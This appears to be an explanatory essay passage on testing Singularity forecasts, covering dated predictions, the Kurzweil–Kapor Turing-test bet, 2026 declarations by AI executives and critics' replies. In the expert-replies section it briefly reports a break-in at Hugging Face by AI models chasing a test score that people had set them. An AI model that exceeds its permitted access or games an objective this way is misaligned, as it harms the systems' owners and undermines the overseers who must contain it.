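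Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Spending is harder to inflate than survey answers, because a company that moves money from researchers to machines loses out if the machines cannot do the work. For now, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes, the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies. The available measures indicate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by late 2026, but METR's overall range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, includes both a modest improvement and a change that would alter most forecasts. None of these measures covers the pace of research in biology or physics.

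## What would show that the claim is false?

Some believers in the Singularity said when they expected it or what would prove them wrong. Vinge did both in 1993, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because he knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, and that a prediction of something "within thirty years" can't be shown false if people keep restarting the thirty years.

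### The dates so far

| Forecast | What was to happen | Latest date | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Progress shoots up without limit | 2025 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2010 | Wrong; he later said 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Computers able to pass a Turing test | About 2020 | He later said 2029 |
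| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity | 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Every failed forecast set too early a date, which suggests that believers tend to underestimate the wait. The sample is biased, though, because someone who expected superintelligence in 2400 had little reason to publish the date. Good claimed only that the machine was more likely than not to be built by his date. If he meant a 60 per cent chance, he allowed a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. His miss is weak evidence against his judgement and no evidence against the recursive improvement he described, which could start in any century.

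In 1990, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in about 2020, but by 2005 he had changed the date to 2029, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*. He was already using 2029 in 2002, so over twelve years the expected wait had shrunk only from thirty years to twenty-seven. But he has kept to 2029 ever since, even though the deadline is now close.

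### Vinge's signs of failure

Vinge also described what people would see if the Singularity were not coming. At a workshop in August 1992, AI researchers disagreed about how far computers were behind the brain. Some thought the largest machines had at least a thousandth of its power, while others thought they might have only a ten-billionth. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the largest machines would match the brain by about 2007 on the first estimate and by about 2042 on the second. The uncertainty about hardware alone therefore spanned about 35 years, longer than Vinge's 25-year window.

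If the larger gap was real, or if machines could not think at all, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

Processor clock speeds stopped rising in about 2005 because faster chips overheated. But manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, and engineers learned to run thousands of chips side by side, which is how companies now train AI. So the sign of failure Vinge described did not appear. This supports him less than it seems to, because chip companies kept up the pace partly by hiring many more researchers. Hardware could have gone on improving that way for decades without any handover.

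### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Kurzweil agreed to a much more precise test. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is the machine. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

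The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, are demanding. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the people.

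The ranking guards against lenient judges, who might call all four candidates human. Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 2, 3 and 3, for a median of 3. If the people's medians are 4, 3 and 2, the computer equals one person and beats another, which is enough. The judges and the human candidates are not allowed to use machine intelligence, so a judge cannot run the answers through detection software.

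A session has at least three trials, and the rules leave a committee to decide how many the computer has to pass. Suppose each of the three judges in a trial has a 20 per cent chance of taking the computer for a person, independently of the others. The computer would then fool two or more of them in about 10 per cent of trials. If it had to do so in only one of three trials, it would have a 28 per cent chance of passing the session, but if it had to do so in all three, its chance would be only about one in a thousand.

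AI systems have already passed a much shorter test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose the human. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who used slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

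A perfect imitation of a person would be judged human 50 per cent of the time, so GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is too high. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this point about an earlier experiment by the same researchers, arguing that a machine should never outperform people at being human. In effect, the judges could tell GPT-4.5 from a person but had the labels the wrong way round, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73 per cent of the time.

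More careful judges would probably do better. The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) followed Turing's original description more closely, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes, which suggests that short time limits help machines. But the machine was GPT-4, an older model, which may explain some of the difference.

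Neither man appears to have conceded by November 2026. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

If Kurzweil loses his bet, his forecast for 2029 will have failed a test he helped to design. A win would show less about the handover, because the test rewards imitation. Jones and Bergen found that judges did well when they picked as human the candidate who didn't know something any AI should know, so to pass, a machine has to hide much of its ability. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over mathematics and still fail the test.

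### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies stopped forecasting the Singularity and began announcing it.

| Speaker | Date | What he appears to have meant | Evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | 20 May | The Singularity is close, and today's AI agents are a rehearsal for it | Progress in AI agents |
| Elon Musk | 22 July | It has arrived | None in his post |
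| Sam Altman | 25 July | The period that AI researchers used to joke about is here | None in the remarks that news outlets quoted |
| Jack Clark | 17 October | AI has begun to speed up science as a whole | Results in coding, mathematics, biology and robotics |

Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis spoke of "the foothills of the singularity". This means the Singularity has not happened yet, but he gave no date for it. Musk's post was a single sentence. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), quotes Altman telling a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Altman also said that he had been waiting for it all his life.

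Clark gave by far the most evidence. In the lecture he published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), he quoted Vinge's sentence about greater-than-human intelligence driving progress. Besides that year's mathematics, he cited viruses researchers had designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs in clinical trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He found it significant that most of these relied on the same underlying technology.

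These examples support the claim that AI contributes to research in several fields, but they do not show that science as a whole has become faster. Clark expected the pace to rise "in the coming years", so his case that the Singularity has begun depends on an acceleration he had yet to observe.

Clark also expects every human scientist to become "more important and powerful" by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. On this account, machines would do most of the work but people would still direct it, which fits poorly with Vinge's view that the creative impetus would no longer come from people at all.

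The lecture cited an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which American output rises 43 per cent in four years, from $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion in 2030. That is more than 9 per cent a year, several times the usual rate. Actual output can be checked against this figure, but Clark presented it as a possibility, so ordinary growth up to 2030 would not prove him wrong.

### A singularity that feels manageable

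Altman had explained his use of the word a year earlier in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "we are past the event horizon". He reported that scientists were already two or three times as productive with AI and called their use of AI to improve AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He acknowledged that this was different from a system rewriting its own code without help.

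Some of the essay's predictions were easy to test. Altman thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and that year's mathematical results suggest he was right. But his account of the Singularity itself rules out very little. He expected it to happen "bit by bit" and to seem "impressive but manageable". People would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back.

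No point on such a curve is special, just as an exponential has no real knee. Someone could have claimed in 1990 or 2010 that the singularity was under way, and the curve would have supported the claim equally well in either year. Only a lasting slowdown would count against the claim.

Vinge's version is much easier to refute. He expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and to bring a "Posthuman era" within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two. If Musk and Altman meant what Vinge meant, they were wrong, because people still ran the laboratories and the governments four months after they spoke.

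### How other experts replied

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. Shivam reports that Russell doubted it because Altman had recently said AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. A company that expects to reach that stage in two years has presumably not handed over its research yet.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He gave a clearer criterion in Popular Science: machines must take over science and engineering, after which progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The mathematics of 2026 meets neither part of this criterion completely. People could not keep up with the manuscripts, but they still chose most of the problems.

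Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their purposes come from the people who set their objectives. But a program may not need to want anything to direct research. It could pick problems by estimating which results other programs would use most, and if nobody reviewed its choices, it would be directing the research. Agrawal could correctly reply that somebody had to choose that rule, but people might have chosen it years ago and not chosen any of the problems since.

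The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word. The Week also reports his argument that people can still switch AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't. Vinge would have accepted the second point, since he thought competition would stop anyone from holding back. In July, when more than 1,100 people in the industry asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao similarly wrote that no one was willing to stop alone. The companies may therefore be unable to stop collectively, even if each can switch off its own machines.

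Vinge listed technological unemployment as a sign that the Singularity was approaching, and ABC News mentions thousands of recent job cuts that companies attributed to AI. Marcus pointed to the "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and later quietly hire people again. He also predicted that no single moment in this decade would be seen as the Singularity. Vinge had said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, so the end of that year will show which expectation was right.

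Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious AI as "made up". In March he had said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, had effectively been achieved. The two statements are consistent, because human-level machines need not improve themselves without limit. Of the people whose comments Shivam collected, only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman. He took the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that AI had already "slipped from our control". But the models were pursuing a test score that people had given them as a goal, so the incident is better evidence of poor containment than of machines with their own aims.

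### Can people cross the line without noticing?

Nick Bostrom suggested that people might enter the Singularity without being able to tell, just as someone who falls into a large black hole feels no change when they cross its event horizon, even though they can never get back.

If he is right, the fact that life feels normal is evidence neither for nor against Altman. But people may still be able to test for an event they cannot notice at the time. An astronaut who had measured the black hole's mass beforehand could calculate when she would cross the horizon. Economists regularly discover turning points late, and the committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier.

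A test of this kind works only if someone says in advance what should follow. Consider a woman who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Singularity began in 2026. She expects a clear speed-up across the sciences by 2030 with 90 per cent probability if it did begin and 30 per cent if it did not. If no speed-up comes, Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%

so her confidence falls sharply. Now suppose she believes in a gentler Singularity, which makes a speed-up only 35 per cent likely. The 0.1 in the formula becomes 0.65, and her confidence falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. The gentler version is safer because it predicts almost the same future as its denial.

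Vinge's version could be harder to confirm than to refute. If superhuman minds transformed the world beyond human understanding, people might be unable to check his forecast. But if scientists in 2040 still understand and direct most research, they will know that no such transformation began in 2026.

### Is belief in the Singularity a faith?

Some critics see the shifting dates and meanings as typical of religion. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven. An announcement that the Singularity has arrived but feels much like ordinary life is open to the same comparison.

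The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, in which believers escape a flawed world for a perfect one and receive new bodies to live in it. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray grouped Kurzweil with earlier people who hoped science would defeat death, including Victorian séance-goers and the Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body. Fisher and Severini add that the writer Megan O'Gieblyn found strong similarities to the ideas of the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

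Kurzweil has encouraged such comparisons. He called the Singularity humanity's "destiny" and wrote that intelligence would spread from Earth until it saturated the universe. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

The Singularity's resemblance to religion doesn't settle whether the forecast is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", and some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis. That resemblance was irrelevant to whether the theory was true, and most of the doubters accepted it after astronomers in the 1960s detected radiation left over from the hot early universe. At most, the Singularity's religious appeal is a reason to give less weight to the number or enthusiasm of its believers, since it offers another explanation of why they believe.

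Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued in *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic* (2012) that this belief rests on faith and not on reason or evidence. They compared the Singularity with the miracles of Christianity, as a momentous event that is distant in time and that nobody has seen. They argued that belief in it is supported neither by proof that a rationalist would accept nor by observations that an empiricist would. They concluded that believers had no adequate grounds, not that the Singularity won't happen.

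Lemaître's example does not answer this charge, which concerns the evidence for the belief rather than its origin. A better answer is that Chalmers stated his premises explicitly, so people can examine his argument without faith. But his most important premise, the proportionality thesis, had almost no evidence behind it in 2012, so the charge was fair against anyone who was certain then. It is weaker against someone who now thinks an intelligence explosion has, say, a one in five chance, because researchers have begun to measure the returns that such an explosion depends on.

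### Versions that can fail

Fisher and Severini similarly distinguish people who regard a transformation as inevitable from those who regard it as likely. They place Vinge and Kurzweil in the first group and Bostrom in the second, because Bostrom made his forecast conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. The table sorts the main claims by what would refute them.

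| Claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| The Singularity will come one day | No delay, however long; only proof that it is impossible |
| Superintelligence will come within centuries unless a defeater intervenes (Chalmers) | Centuries of determined work without it |
| Greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 (Vinge) | Its absence at the start of 2031 |
| The Singularity by 2045 (Kurzweil) | Its absence at the start of 2046 |
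| Progress is a smooth, accelerating curve (Altman) | A lasting slowdown |
| Science as a whole will speed up in the coming years (Clark) | No speed-up, once he has named a date and a measure |
| AI progress can sustain its own acceleration | Progress that fades when the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed |

Vinge named a date for the Singularity, which evidence could refute, but he also wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Almost no evidence could refute this second claim, because if the Singularity never comes, a believer can always conclude that it was impossible.

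Claims about acceleration can be proved false within months if they are precise enough. According to Forbes figures cited by Shivam, the gaps between Anthropic's leading models shrank from 444 days to 186 and then 73. Each gap was about 0.4 times the one before. If that pattern had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days in 2026.

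Another test of the handover is whether people still improve the result in a given field. In chess, for example, Kasparov played the first match between teams of a person and a computer in 1998, a contest Vinge had hoped to see. For some years, good teams beat the best programs playing alone. As the programs improved, people contributed less, until a human partner was more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one.

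A funder could run the same comparison in research by giving one group of AI systems a set of open problems in, for example, battery chemistry, and an identical group the same problems plus a few experienced chemists. After two years, judges could compare the results without knowing which group produced them. The funder could also let each group choose its own problems, to test who directs the research. If the groups with chemists kept winning by a wide margin, the handover would not have happened in that field, whatever share of the work the machines did.
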